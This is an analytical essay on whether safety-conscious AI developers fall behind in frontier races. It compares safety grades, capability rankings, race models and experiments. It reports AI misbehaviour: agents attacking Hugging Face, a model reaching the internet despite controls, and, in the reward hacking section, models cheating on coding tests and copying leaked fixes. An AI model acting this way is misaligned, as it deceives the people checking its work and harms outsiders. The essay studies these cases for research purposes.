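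xAI does better in other capability rankings. Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's AI institute, reports ratings from March based on which of two models' answers people prefer. Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Even Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that people prefer its answer only about 53% of the time. Across the six listed companies that also have a safety score, the correlation between rating and safety score is 0.6.

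In July, xAI, which has a failing safety grade, reached third place on at least one serious ranking. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) placed xAI's Grok 4.5 behind only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and ahead of Google's. In October, a new version of the Artificial Analysis index gave Anthropic's best model 58 points, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46. In the summer, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had narrowly beaten Google's best model on Epoch AI's index. The safety index does not grade Moonshot.

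### What the grades measure

A low safety score is an imperfect sign of how much safety work a company skips. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, such as whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models. Others cover military use, user privacy and protection for whistleblowers. Doing badly on all of these would save a company very little research time.

Risk assessment, which covers the tests that companies have run on their current models, is the most relevant of the index's six domains. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ in it, Meta a D+, xAI a D− and the other four an F. Scores in this domain alone have the same 0.75 correlation with September capability as the overall scores, so the index's irrelevant indicators do not explain the correlation.

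Published policy can make a company look more careful than it is. The Future of Life Institute calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", based on the conduct of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Meta has a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper, but it has enforced an agreement that stops a former employee from criticising the company. The institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely, instead of afterwards. Delaying the assessment is a shortcut that could help a company's research, and OpenAI took it while holding the institute's second-best grade. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than seven weeks after the graders stopped collecting evidence.

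A developer's practice can also be better than its policy. The index criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Later in the year, OpenAI paused some of its training and Anthropic delayed a pre-training run, both without an agreement that rivals would do the same.

The Chinese companies' grades may depend more on their country than on the companies themselves. Neither Z.ai nor Alibaba has published a safety framework, and the institute thinks their ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation.

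A simpler measure of care is whether a developer publishes a safety report with each new model. Forkast notes that Anthropic has published safety documentation for every model since Claude 2, and that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 described cases where the model overstepped its instructions. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 without a safety report. This measure puts the same companies at the top as the index does, and the same one near the bottom, but the two are only partly independent because the index also rewards disclosure.

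### Why careful developers might rank higher

Being careful may not have put these companies ahead. They may be able to afford more safety staff because they lead. If so, grades should rise after a company receives a lot of money. xAI is a useful case because Grok 4.5 was its first model after it went public and bought the coding company Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The missing safety report suggests that money alone does not make a company careful, but a new safety team would need time to produce results, so the next edition of the index should be more informative.

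Leading developers also reach dangerous capabilities first, which gives them more to test and report. Comparing companies when their models were equally capable, even if that was years apart, would check for this effect. Anthropic was already publishing safety documentation when it released Claude 2 in 2023, which scored 119.5 on Epoch AI's index. Grok 4.5 scored far higher, at 153.9, so xAI had plenty to report. A fuller comparison would also count the weeks each company spent testing at a given capability level.

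Amodei argues that talented researchers may prefer companies that are strong in both research and safety. If so, a company whose safety record worsens should lose staff first and fall behind later. xAI dropped from fourth to seventh place in the safety index between December 2025 and July 2026, yet its best model was about six points behind the leader both in early December and in September. Meta climbed from sixth to fourth, and its gap to the leader shrank from 20 points to seven. Meta's change fits the explanation and xAI's does not, but nine months may be too short for departures to affect a company's models. The purchase of Cursor could also have replaced any staff xAI lost.

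The last possibility is that graders reward openness. Five companies answered the institute's survey, and they are the five with the highest scores. A secretive company could be doing more safety work than its grade reflects. To test this, graders would need measurements that don't depend on a company's cooperation.

The index's current-harms domain comes closest to measuring safety separately from openness, because it includes several safety benchmarks that outsiders can run. Grades in that domain correlate with September capability at 0.78, about as strongly as the overall scores do, so openness probably doesn't explain the whole correlation. But more capable models may do better on safety benchmarks because they understand requests better, and the domain also covers matters such as privacy. If companies such as xAI and DeepSeek agreed, an evaluator with the kind of access METR had at Anthropic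 could settle more of this by recording how long safety checks delayed each company's work.

Shortcuts may still save time. If being one standard deviation less careful than average saves a developer a month, the September order would imply a correlation of about −0.8 between carelessness and ability. If it saves three months, the correlation would have to be about −0.9. Either is possible, so the present order is evidence only about the combined effect of shortcuts and ability.

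### Computing power, money and talent

Differences in computing power are very large, but they don't explain the capability ranking of the American companies well. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, ranks Google first in computing power, followed by xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, the capability ranking of those five was Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. The rank correlation between the two lists is −0.6. FutureSearch also thinks Anthropic has by far the least access to data of its own.

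That list is somewhat out of date. On it, xAI has a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and plans for more than a million. Epoch AI has since named a site that Amazon built for Anthropic as the largest known AI data centre, with the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and a cost of about $35 billion. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to be as short of chips as the list implies.

Estimates for individual models also suggest that computing power alone does not determine which developer is ahead. Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative, put the training of xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that of OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later, at about 6.6 × 10²⁵. By these estimates, Grok 4 used nearly eight times as much computing power, yet it scored three points lower. DeepSeek-V3.2, released less than five months after Grok 4, scored within half a point of it with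 less than a hundredth of the computing power. Later developers benefit from better methods, some of which they learn from earlier models, so they need much less computing power to follow the leaders than to lead.

The link is clearer across countries. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the US since 2022 and about 10% to China. The three Chinese companies in the table were five to nine months behind in September. Epoch AI finds a slightly shorter average lag of four months in 2026 for the best models with downloadable weights, many of which are Chinese.

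Google DeepMind is the best example of what extra resources can do. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September, 12 points below Astra. Gemini 4 Argon, released to the public on 13 October, scored 166 and cut the gap to three points. At 14 points a year, the lag fell from ten months to less than three. The company attributed Argon's above-trend result to more computing power and organisational investment. Flash models are smaller than the company's best, so part of the jump came from releasing a large model again. Even so, the reduction in the lag was several times the length of the 2026 training pauses.

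Spending does not always produce such a jump. FutureSearch says Meta planned capital spending of more than $40 billion for 2026 but had gained little from its spending on Llama 4, its 2025 model. Meta's best public model was about 17 months behind the leader in December 2025 and about six months behind by September 2026. The December figure overstates Meta's lag, because that model was already eight months old.

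Talent is harder to measure than computing power. Axios reports that xAI trained Grok 4.5 alongside Cursor, whose engineers specialised in AI coding tools, and coding was one of the model's strengths. But xAI acquired money, engineers and a product at about the same time, so its progress does not show how much the engineers contributed. With large amounts of computing power, xAI and Meta got to within about six months of the frontier. Much of the remaining gap to Anthropic and OpenAI must have another cause, probably research skill and earlier choices about what to work on.

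### How the gaps compare with the time shortcuts save

The gaps between developers can be measured in months, as can the delays caused by safety work. In September, the standard deviation of the nine companies' positions was five months, or three without Mistral. A second method, which counts the months from when any model first matched a company's score to that company's own release, gives similar gaps. By this method, the six companies in the middle of the table were five to seven months behind.

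These figures include any time developers have already saved by being careless, so they do not measure ability alone. They also cover only public models, so a company that tests a model for months before release looks slower at training models than it is. This would hide part of any link between care and capability.

Shortcuts matter more with a three-month spread, which is half the one used in the earlier examples. If two of five equally able companies accept a six-week delay, one of the other three wins about 75% of the time, compared with 68% with a six-month spread and 60% if no company delayed. Monitoring overheads still have little effect. When some companies bear the full overhead and others do no monitoring, the winner is less careful than average about 58% of the time, up from 54% with the six-month spread.

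Differences in ability and resources affect a developer's progress roughly twice as much as a six-week delay and several times as much as monitoring does. They usually determine which developer is ahead, but one long delay could still decide a close race.

### Whether a final sprint would be different

Someone could accept all this and still argue that today's order is a poor guide to the last months before dangerous capability, when leads may be short and careful companies may have much more safety work to do. Leads are already short. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in 2023, but no later model has led for much more than three months. On 1 September, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI by less than a point, or about 20 days. If both had been about to reach dangerous capability, a six-week delay at Anthropic alone would have put OpenAI first.

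In that case, the company with the second-best safety score would have benefited. When only the companies at the very front can win, shortcuts can affect only which of them does. Those companies are more careful than average, although the best overall grade among them is only a C+. To overtake the leaders in September, xAI would have needed to gain more than five months on Anthropic and nearly five on OpenAI.

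The more careful developers could fall behind if safety work delayed them long enough. If Anthropic and OpenAI had both stopped for six months while everyone else kept their usual pace, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and xAI would have passed them, with DeepSeek and Meta just behind. A delay of that length is conceivable, since OpenAI spent seven months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it. But the followers might have slowed down, because they learn from the leaders' public models and would have had no new ones to learn from.

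The leaders might also refuse to stop for so long. Some companies have weakened their pledges to pause by making them depend on what competitors do. If the leaders dropped their precautions in a final sprint, careless rivals would be less likely to overtake them, but the winner would then be about as careless as everyone else.

The order could also change before any sprint begins. Google DeepMind and Meta both caught up by many months in 2026, and xAI already has one of the largest stocks of chips. If xAI closed most of its five-month gap through spending and hiring, skipping even a few weeks of safety work might put it first.

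## Whether falling behind makes developers less careful

The developers with the worst safety grades in 2026 were mostly behind, and that might be part of the reason for their grades. A company that expects to lose may cut corners to catch up. If so, the least careful developer would start out behind, and it would win only if its shortcuts saved more time than it had to make up.

Suppose a developer is four months behind a careful leader and can save six weeks by skipping safety work. If both keep to their schedules, it will still be more than two and a half months behind. To catch up, it would have to save six weeks on each of three generations of models while the leader stayed careful.

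Schedules slip, however, so suppose the final gap varies around its expected size with a standard deviation of three months. If the leader stays careful, the follower has a 9% chance of winning without the shortcut and a 19% chance with it. The same shortcut would raise the leader's chance by only about five percentage points, because the leader would probably win anyway. The follower therefore has more reason to cut corners, much as the less capable teams do in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model when each team knows only its own capability.

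The size of the gap matters a great deal. Saving six weeks would have more than closed the 20-day gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in September.

### A laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) comes closest to testing this directly. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers 338 of them, from 172 pairs.

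Each player ran an imaginary company and could see everything the competitor had done. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved their company one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round. When it ended, the player with more steps won a prize worth £2, and tied players shared it.

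Unsafe choices put a player's earnings at risk only if the player won or tied. The chance of losing everything earned in the race was then the share of rounds the player had played unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner who had played half the rounds unsafely had a 5%, 30% or 45% chance of losing those earnings.

After the first round, players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers had predicted that the 90% group would be more careful than the 60% group, but it was not.

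The result about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, and it depends on the statistical model. The table shows how two circumstances multiply the odds of an unsafe choice. (The p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.)

| Statistical model | Player is one step further behind | Competitor's last move was unsafe |
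|---|---|---|
| Full model, allowing for the player's first-round choice | 1.34 (p = 0.048) | 1.83 (p = 0.002) |
| Full model, ignoring the first-round choice | 1.27 (p = 0.11) | 1.90 (p = 0.001) |
| Simpler model without interactions, ignoring the first-round choice | 0.90 (p < 0.1) | 2.37 (p < 0.001) |
| Model that gives each pair its own baseline | 1.33 (p = 0.06) | 1.33 (p = 0.06) |

Multiplying the odds by 1.34 raises a 50% chance of an unsafe choice to 57%. Outside the simpler model, the figures for falling behind apply only when both players have just played safe. But in the full model's estimates, players who had just played unsafe were somewhat more likely to do so again if they were ahead.

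The competitor's last move is the better predictor. In the first row, it raises a 50% chance to 65%, although the effect is weaker in the last row. The experiment therefore gives more support to the idea that players copy a careless rival than to the idea that falling behind makes them careless.

The rules also make these two effects hard to separate. Players start level and can gain a lead only through unsafe moves, so a player falls behind only by being more careful than the competitor. Being one step behind means the competitor has made two more unsafe moves. A real company may be behind because it has fewer chips or weaker researchers, but no player in the game is behind for such reasons. The game also can't test the selection claim, because the less careful player always wins unless the players tie.

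Unlike these players, companies also face regulators and customers, can hide much of what they do, and can hurt people outside the race when they fail. The players knew exactly how much faster the unsafe option was, while no company knows exactly how much its safety work slows it down. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people respond to a rival's carelessness in a simple race, but weak evidence of how much a company's position affects its safety work.

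### What models assume about speed

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, find that a wider gap can make development safer or more dangerous, depending on how strongly safety trades off against performance. Developers in their model buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning. The odds that it avoids causing a disaster are proportional to

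(computing power spent on safety)^α / (performance)^θ.

The exponent α measures how much safety improves with more computing power, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 0, a stronger system is no harder to make safe. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of avoiding a disaster unless the developer spends more on safety.

The researchers model one developer as better at turning computing power into performance, then compare the effect of giving cheaper chips to that developer or to its weaker rival. When θ is low, both are willing to invest in safety. Helping the stronger developer then does more harm than helping the weaker one, because the wider gap pushes the weaker one to cut corners. When θ is high, close rivals push each other to cut back on safety, and a wider gap lets the leader be more careful.

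This pattern applies if every developer can cause a disaster. If only the winner can, helping the stronger developer is better whenever θ is above −1, presumably because a desperate follower seldom wins. Jensen and colleagues assume the speed advantage, trying many values of θ without estimating the real one. They also check their results numerically for a range of inputs instead of proving them.

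In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each advance their AI's capability at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research raises the safe level of capability at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. Once the more advanced firm passes that level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's capability at rate β.

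If the firms are tied exactly at the safe level, their behaviour depends on λ, a measure of the disaster risk they would face by racing.

| Disaster risk from racing | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not keeping pace with safety |
| λ between the two limits | Either one |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Keeping pace with safety, but not both racing whatever happens |

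With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. There are two limits because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less profit growth if its rival slows down too. Between the limits, both firms would be better off slowing down together, but neither gains by slowing down against a rival that always races. If the firms are tied slightly above the safe level, they can also both pause until safety catches up.

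In the cautious equilibrium, a firm that is behind runs at full speed, while the leader may pause and let it catch up. The follower's speed adds no danger until it reaches the front, because the risk depends only on the more advanced firm.

Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal models. If g is 0.5 and rivals see a new model four months late, a firm that secretly races can gain two months of full-speed progress before anyone notices.

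Fudenberg and Koh also assume the speed advantage, since each firm in their model chooses how fast to go. Safety research advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, so the model covers waiting for that research but not the time that tests or monitoring take.

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* examines what one developer achieves by slowing down alone. In its main scenario, three developers each put 50% of their computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The first four columns below come from the paper, and the last two follow from its formulas.

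| One developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe if it acts alone | Chance if the same share binds all three | How far it falls behind | Its chance of winning the commercial prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% | – | 33% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 10 months | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14 months | 15% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 49 months | 1% |

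Even a developer that almost stops its capability research reduces risk only about a quarter as much as a rule binding all three developers would. Its rivals slow down a little in these cases, but Gan notes that they could speed up if the prize were smaller.

Gan derives the delay from the arrival-time formula used earlier, which assumes a link between computing power and the pace of research. Gan also sets the value of arriving early so that racing developers would choose the 50% share, which means he assumes a fast race and calculates what would motivate it. Every developer in the table spends 5% of its computing power on safety, and the restrained one differs by doing less capability research, so the results do not show how much safety work delays a developer.

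### Policies that depend on rivals

Some developers' safety policies take rivals' conduct into account. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks from its models. The company wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause.

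OpenAI said it would make the adjustment only if it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, and judged that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. In 2026, OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's clause depends on what a rival releases, not on who is ahead. This resembles the behaviour of the players who copied an unsafe competitor, except that OpenAI promises not to copy a rival fully.

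Anthropic changed its policy more substantially. According to Semafor, it had promised to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February (Anthropic, 2026). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet.

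The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a reason very close to the selection claim. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

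Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It commits to following those recommendations only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, permits it to be less careful if a rival is careless.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. He considers blaming competitive pressure oversimplified but not wrong. Anthropic was already one of the leading developers at the time, so being far behind cannot explain the change, but fear of being overtaken could.

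### Acting on a belief about speed

Developers respond to the speed advantage they expect, which may be larger than the real one. The follower in the earlier example thinks a shortcut will save six weeks and raise its chance of winning from 9% to 19%. If most of the skipped work would have run alongside training, so that the shortcut saves only one week, the follower's chance rises only to about 10%, even though it has skipped all the safety work. If the leader makes the same mistake, both become less careful and their order in the race hardly changes.

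Developers can therefore feel strong pressure to cut safety corners even when doing so has little effect on who wins. They may not learn this from experience, because a company that skips a test never finds out exactly when it would have finished if it had run the test.

Beliefs about rivals can have the same effect. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider two firms that would each prefer to stop if the other did, but suspect that the other might be reckless and never stop. If trust is low enough, both continue until disaster strikes, even when neither is reckless. The paper quotes Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if their competitors did too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

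That summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition acknowledging that competitive pressure kept any company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. But OpenAI had already paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, without waiting for its rivals.

Anthropic's later delay to pre-training is better counter-evidence because no incident prompted it. The company no longer promised to pause, but it had said in April that it could still do so even when its policy did not require it (Anthropic, 2026).

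Both companies were at or near the front when they slowed down. When Anthropic announced its delay, its latest model had just beaten OpenAI's record by about four months of progress. In the two-company example, a leader with that advantage can accept a six-week delay and still win four times out of five. The 2026 delays show that a leading developer will sometimes slow down alone, but neither company was four months behind at the time.

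## Whether careless organisations are also worse engineers

Careless developers may also be behind because they are worse at engineering. According to this competence hypothesis, organisations that are more careless about safety tend to have lower engineering ability, so the least careful developers lose the time they save on safety work to their own defects. The correlation r between ability and carelessness in the selection condition would then be negative.

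The hypothesis describes a tendency, so one careless company with excellent engineers would not refute it. But only a handful of companies are in the race, and such a company could win it.

### Why carelessness and poor engineering might go together

Good management could make a company both careful about safety and good at engineering. A company that makes clear who is responsible for what, reviews its work and investigates its mistakes will probably do so for both training runs and safety tests. If so, forcing a badly managed company to run more safety tests would make it more careful without making it better at engineering.

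Checking could also save time directly, by finding faults while they are cheap to fix. Suppose a check takes c weeks and always finds a certain fault if it is there. The repair takes E weeks if the developer finds the fault early, but the fault costs L weeks if it turns up in the middle of a training run. The check saves time on average if

chance of the fault > c / (L − E).

If the check and the early repair each take a week and late discovery delays the work by eight, the threshold is 1/7, or about 14%. A company that skips the check when the fault is more likely than that will usually be slower as a result. This effect lowers b, the time saved by carelessness, so it should not also count towards r.

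A third possibility is sorting, in which strong engineers avoid careless employers. They may dislike cleaning up after other people or not want to be responsible for an accident. Amodei makes this kind of argument when he says that responsible companies attract talent.

However, hurry and a tolerance for risk might produce both shortcuts and fast learning. A company that tries ten untested training methods in a month and drops the eight that fail may learn more than one that spends the month approving two. If that is typical, r is positive. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, a research programme on software teams, described the same pressure to TechTarget, saying that companies always want to move faster and that "stability kind of comes second".

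### Speed and reliability in software teams

The best-known evidence that speed and quality go together comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), which Google has owned since 2018. DORA surveyed software professionals every year for more than a decade, asking them how quickly their team's changes reach users and how often those changes go wrong. RedMonk (2024), an analyst firm, quotes DORA as saying that six years of research had consistently shown speed and stability to be "outcomes that enable each other".

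The pattern weakened in 2024. That year, DORA (2024) sorted teams into four groups.

| Group | Share of respondents | Time for a change to reach users | Changes that fail | Time to recover from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 19% | Less than a day | 5% | Less than an hour |
| High | 22% | A day to a week | 20% | Less than a day |
| Medium | 35% | A week to a month | 10% | Less than a day |
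| Low | 25% | One to six months | 40% | A week to a month |

The fastest teams in DORA's survey were also the most reliable, and the slowest were the least reliable. But between the two middle groups, which made up 57% of respondents, the faster group's changes failed twice as often. DORA called the faster group "high" performers and the more reliable one "medium", but conceded that there may be no universal answer to which is better.

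DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), the latest edition, drew on nearly 5,000 respondents and replaced the four groups with seven team profiles. It calls the trade-off between speed and stability a "myth" because two profiles, with about 40% of respondents, do well on both. This shows that teams can be both fast and reliable, but not that faster teams are generally more reliable. Another 15% of respondents belong to a profile that is very stable but rather slow.

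AI use complicates the pattern further. In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in throughput (the speed of delivering changes) and a 7.2% rise in instability. By 2025, greater AI use was associated with higher throughput, but still with more instability. RedMonk's *DORA 2025* (2025) concludes that AI improves results at nearly every level except stability.

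Frontier developers are probably among the heaviest users of AI for coding. Anthropic said it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, as quoted by Coelho (2026) in *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*. At a constant failure rate, that increase would mean about twelve times as many failures. DORA has no data on work at this pace. In its 2025 survey, 61% of respondents had never used AI as an agent that works largely unsupervised, and there will be no 2026 edition, according to Circei (2026) in *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*.

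DORA's surveys show only that speed and reliability are correlated. Good management could make a team both fast and reliable without either causing the other. People who like their team may also rate everything about it generously, which would make speed and reliability look more closely linked than they are.

Everyday software failures are also a poor model for catastrophes. An elite team that releases two changes a day, 5% of which fail, has a failure about every ten days. A low-performing team that releases one change a quarter, 40% of which fail, has one about every seven and a half months. The elite team has many more failures but does well because it fixes each one within an hour. An AI developer cannot reverse the theft of its model's weights. Methods that rely on failing often and recovering quickly may make a company faster without making it safer against accidents it cannot undo.

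### Textile mills and workplace inspections

Randomised studies in other industries can show cause and effect. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants at large Indian textile firms and compared them with other plants. The study began with 17 firms, whose factories were often dirty and disorganised. Checking and mending defective cloth occupied 19% of the workforce on average, according to the research network J-PAL.

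Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, reports that defects fell by roughly half and output rose by 9.4%. Machines also broke down less often because the plants maintained them regularly, and incentive schemes improved attendance. The researchers estimated that profits rose by about $325,000 a year per plant.

This is good evidence that management can affect both quality and speed, since the same programme improved both. It is weaker evidence that preventing defects saves time by itself, because the plants changed several practices at once. If the mending work fell in proportion to the defects, the reduction would have freed nearly a tenth of the workforce, which could explain a good part of the gain.

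An early version of *Does Management Matter?* explains why the experiment was necessary. Better-managed firms were already known to be more productive, but neglecting quality control might still have been a sensible choice for firms in poor countries, where low wages could make defects cheap to fix. An AI developer with plenty of chips could likewise find it cheaper to repeat a spoiled experiment than to prevent the fault.

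The mills also probably had more room for improvement than a frontier developer does. Their defects were oil stains and broken threads, which appear every day and cost the owner money, so they are very different from a rare disaster that mostly hurts other people.

Workplace injuries are closer to the subject because they mainly harm people other than the owner. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's safety regulator had randomly picked for inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. The random choice matters because inspected and uninspected workplaces usually differ in other ways. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that non-randomized comparisons can be highly inaccurate even after statistical adjustment.

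Levine (2012) testified to a US House committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no harm to the firms' survival, sales or credit ratings, and no effect on employment or wages.

The study therefore shows that inspections reduced injuries, and suggests that the extra care cost the firms little. But a regulator that picks workplaces at random makes good and bad firms alike more careful, so the result is evidence about b, not r. It also gives only limited support to the idea that care makes a firm more productive, because compensation costs fell but Levine reported no gain in sales. The study could also have missed small losses, and a delay of a few weeks can matter in a close race between AI developers.

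Levine also said that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. If so, self-interest alone had not led many firms to do safety work that would have paid for itself. But injuries are common enough to count across a few hundred workplaces, and the study provides little evidence about accidents so rare that most firms never have one.

### Reward hacking

In AI development, reward hacking is the clearest example of a fault that harms both safety and the product. A model that earns reward without doing its task is learning to deceive whoever checks its work, and its developer can't tell from its scores whether the model is improving.

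*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes reward hacking in repository-repair tasks, in which a model has to fix a fault in real software. Agents sometimes found the fix that the software's maintainers had already published and used it to write their own, instead of working out a repair. The developers noticed this in early experiments and responded by adding alignment data partway through training and preparing the environments to deal with leaked solutions. They treat reward hacking as an engineering problem because it raises scores "without improving task performance".

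A developer still has work to do after closing the obvious loopholes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that coding tests usually check only the finished code, so a model can pass them by cheating. Removing leaked answers before training helps, but as models improve they find shortcuts that nobody anticipated. The model's developers therefore built a system to monitor how it reaches its answers. A company that skipped this monitoring would see excellent scores and might not discover for some time that they were a poor measure of the model's ability.

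*It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026) tested whether correcting a model's behaviour can also improve its work. It used RL to reward cheating in two models, one trained on rules grounded in values and the other on rules simply assigned to it. It tested both on coding problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass them only by cheating. It then repaired the tests to measure how well the models could code.

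Rewarding cheating made the models better at one set of repaired problems and worse at the other. When the researchers mixed in training on a constitution, a written set of principles, the first model's score on one set rose from 66% to 82%, and the second model's score on the other set rose from 49% to 57%. Mixing in ordinary chat training produced no such rise.

So safety training can come with better coding. But each gain appeared in only one of the two models, and the scores measure coding ability separately from how often the models cheat, so they don't prove that less cheating caused the improvement. One set of scores also rose after training that rewarded cheating, so tolerating this fault does not always make a model worse at coding.

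How a developer builds its training tasks also affects how often its models cheat. After ordinary coding RL, on tasks that nobody had deliberately made easy to cheat on, the models cheated on 0.5% and 6.4% of one set of problems. After RL that rewarded cheating, they cheated on 52% and 13%. A company that carelessly let exploitable tasks into its training would therefore risk producing a less honest model, and possibly a less useful one.

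Reward hacking supports the competence hypothesis because weaker engineers are presumably worse at preventing it. But even a company indifferent to other people's safety would want to prevent it, since it needs to know whether its models work. Xiaomi, which is not among the nine companies in the safety index, justifies its work on preventing reward hacking by the effect on performance.

### Staff departures and the case of xAI

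xAI has the lowest safety grade of the American developers, so the competence hypothesis predicts that its engineering should be weak. There is some evidence of disorder. In June 2026, a former engineer sued the company, claiming that it had fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Сизов (2026), in *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*, relays further details from TechCrunch. The engineer, Devin Kim, left in September 2025. He says he complained repeatedly that xAI was not making safety a priority while it built its chatbot, Grok, and that he worried it might encourage discrimination or spread information about weapons of mass destruction.

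The complaint also says that after Grok compared itself to Hitler, Kim worked on reassessing the model's political bias. If so, xAI spent an engineer's time on a fault that earlier testing might have caught. But these are one side's allegations in a lawsuit, and they describe only one person's work.

Reports of wider problems are weaker evidence still. *Chaos at xAI* (Elmarhar, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg article about an internal identity crisis at the company. The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reports that SpaceX's AI group, which now includes xAI, laid off about 60 people who had worked on its image and video tool. The layoffs might reflect bad planning or a sensible decision to concentrate on something else. Any internal problems had not stopped xAI from building Grok 4.5, which came close to the frontier.

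People also resign over safety at companies with good safety grades. Barrett (2026) reports in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within about a week of each other in February 2026. Those two companies had the best safety scores in July. They probably employ more people who would resign over safety, so the number of resignations is a bad measure of carelessness.

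Engineers' choice of employer slows a careless company only if those who make its models more capable leave or refuse to join. If it loses only its safety researchers, it becomes less careful but may train models just as fast as before. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures on this for the main developers. The journalist Jennifer Riggins, whom Coelho interviewed, says that many talented people are moving to Anthropic, but she connects the company's recruiting with its engineering tools. Engineers may also choose an employer for its pay, its chips or its chance of winning, and a careless company can offer all of these.

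### Carelessness about the product and about outsiders

OpenAI's record is evidence against a simple version of the competence hypothesis, because it suggests that excellent engineers can leave serious gaps in security. The company was at or near the frontier throughout 2026, yet its agents attacked Hugging Face, and another model got onto the internet after the company had strengthened its controls.

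A developer can be careless in two ways. It can be careless about its own product, leaving faults that harm the developer itself, such as a spoiled training run or a model that cheats on its tasks. It can also be careless about harm to outsiders, such as an attack on another company's computers or help for someone building a biological weapon.

A developer's engineering competence should correlate mainly with how much it cares about its product. Product faults appear fairly quickly and lose the developer time or money, and it learns from them what to check next time. A company that kept making them would almost certainly fall behind.

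Harm to outsiders gives a developer much less reason to learn. In the formula for whether a check saves time, L is the delay the fault will later cause the developer. If a fault hurts only other people and nobody holds the developer responsible, L is zero, and the check never saves time, however likely the fault is. A skilled company that didn't care about outsiders would skip it. Such a company might even be better than its rivals at working out which checks it could skip without harming itself.

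The two kinds of care do overlap. Restricting what an agent can reach protects other companies' computers as well as the developer's own, and the same logs help staff investigate both failed training runs and break-ins. OpenAI also lost two weeks of RL training because of its attack on an outsider. So a developer with good engineering habits will probably prevent some harm to outsiders without specifically trying to.

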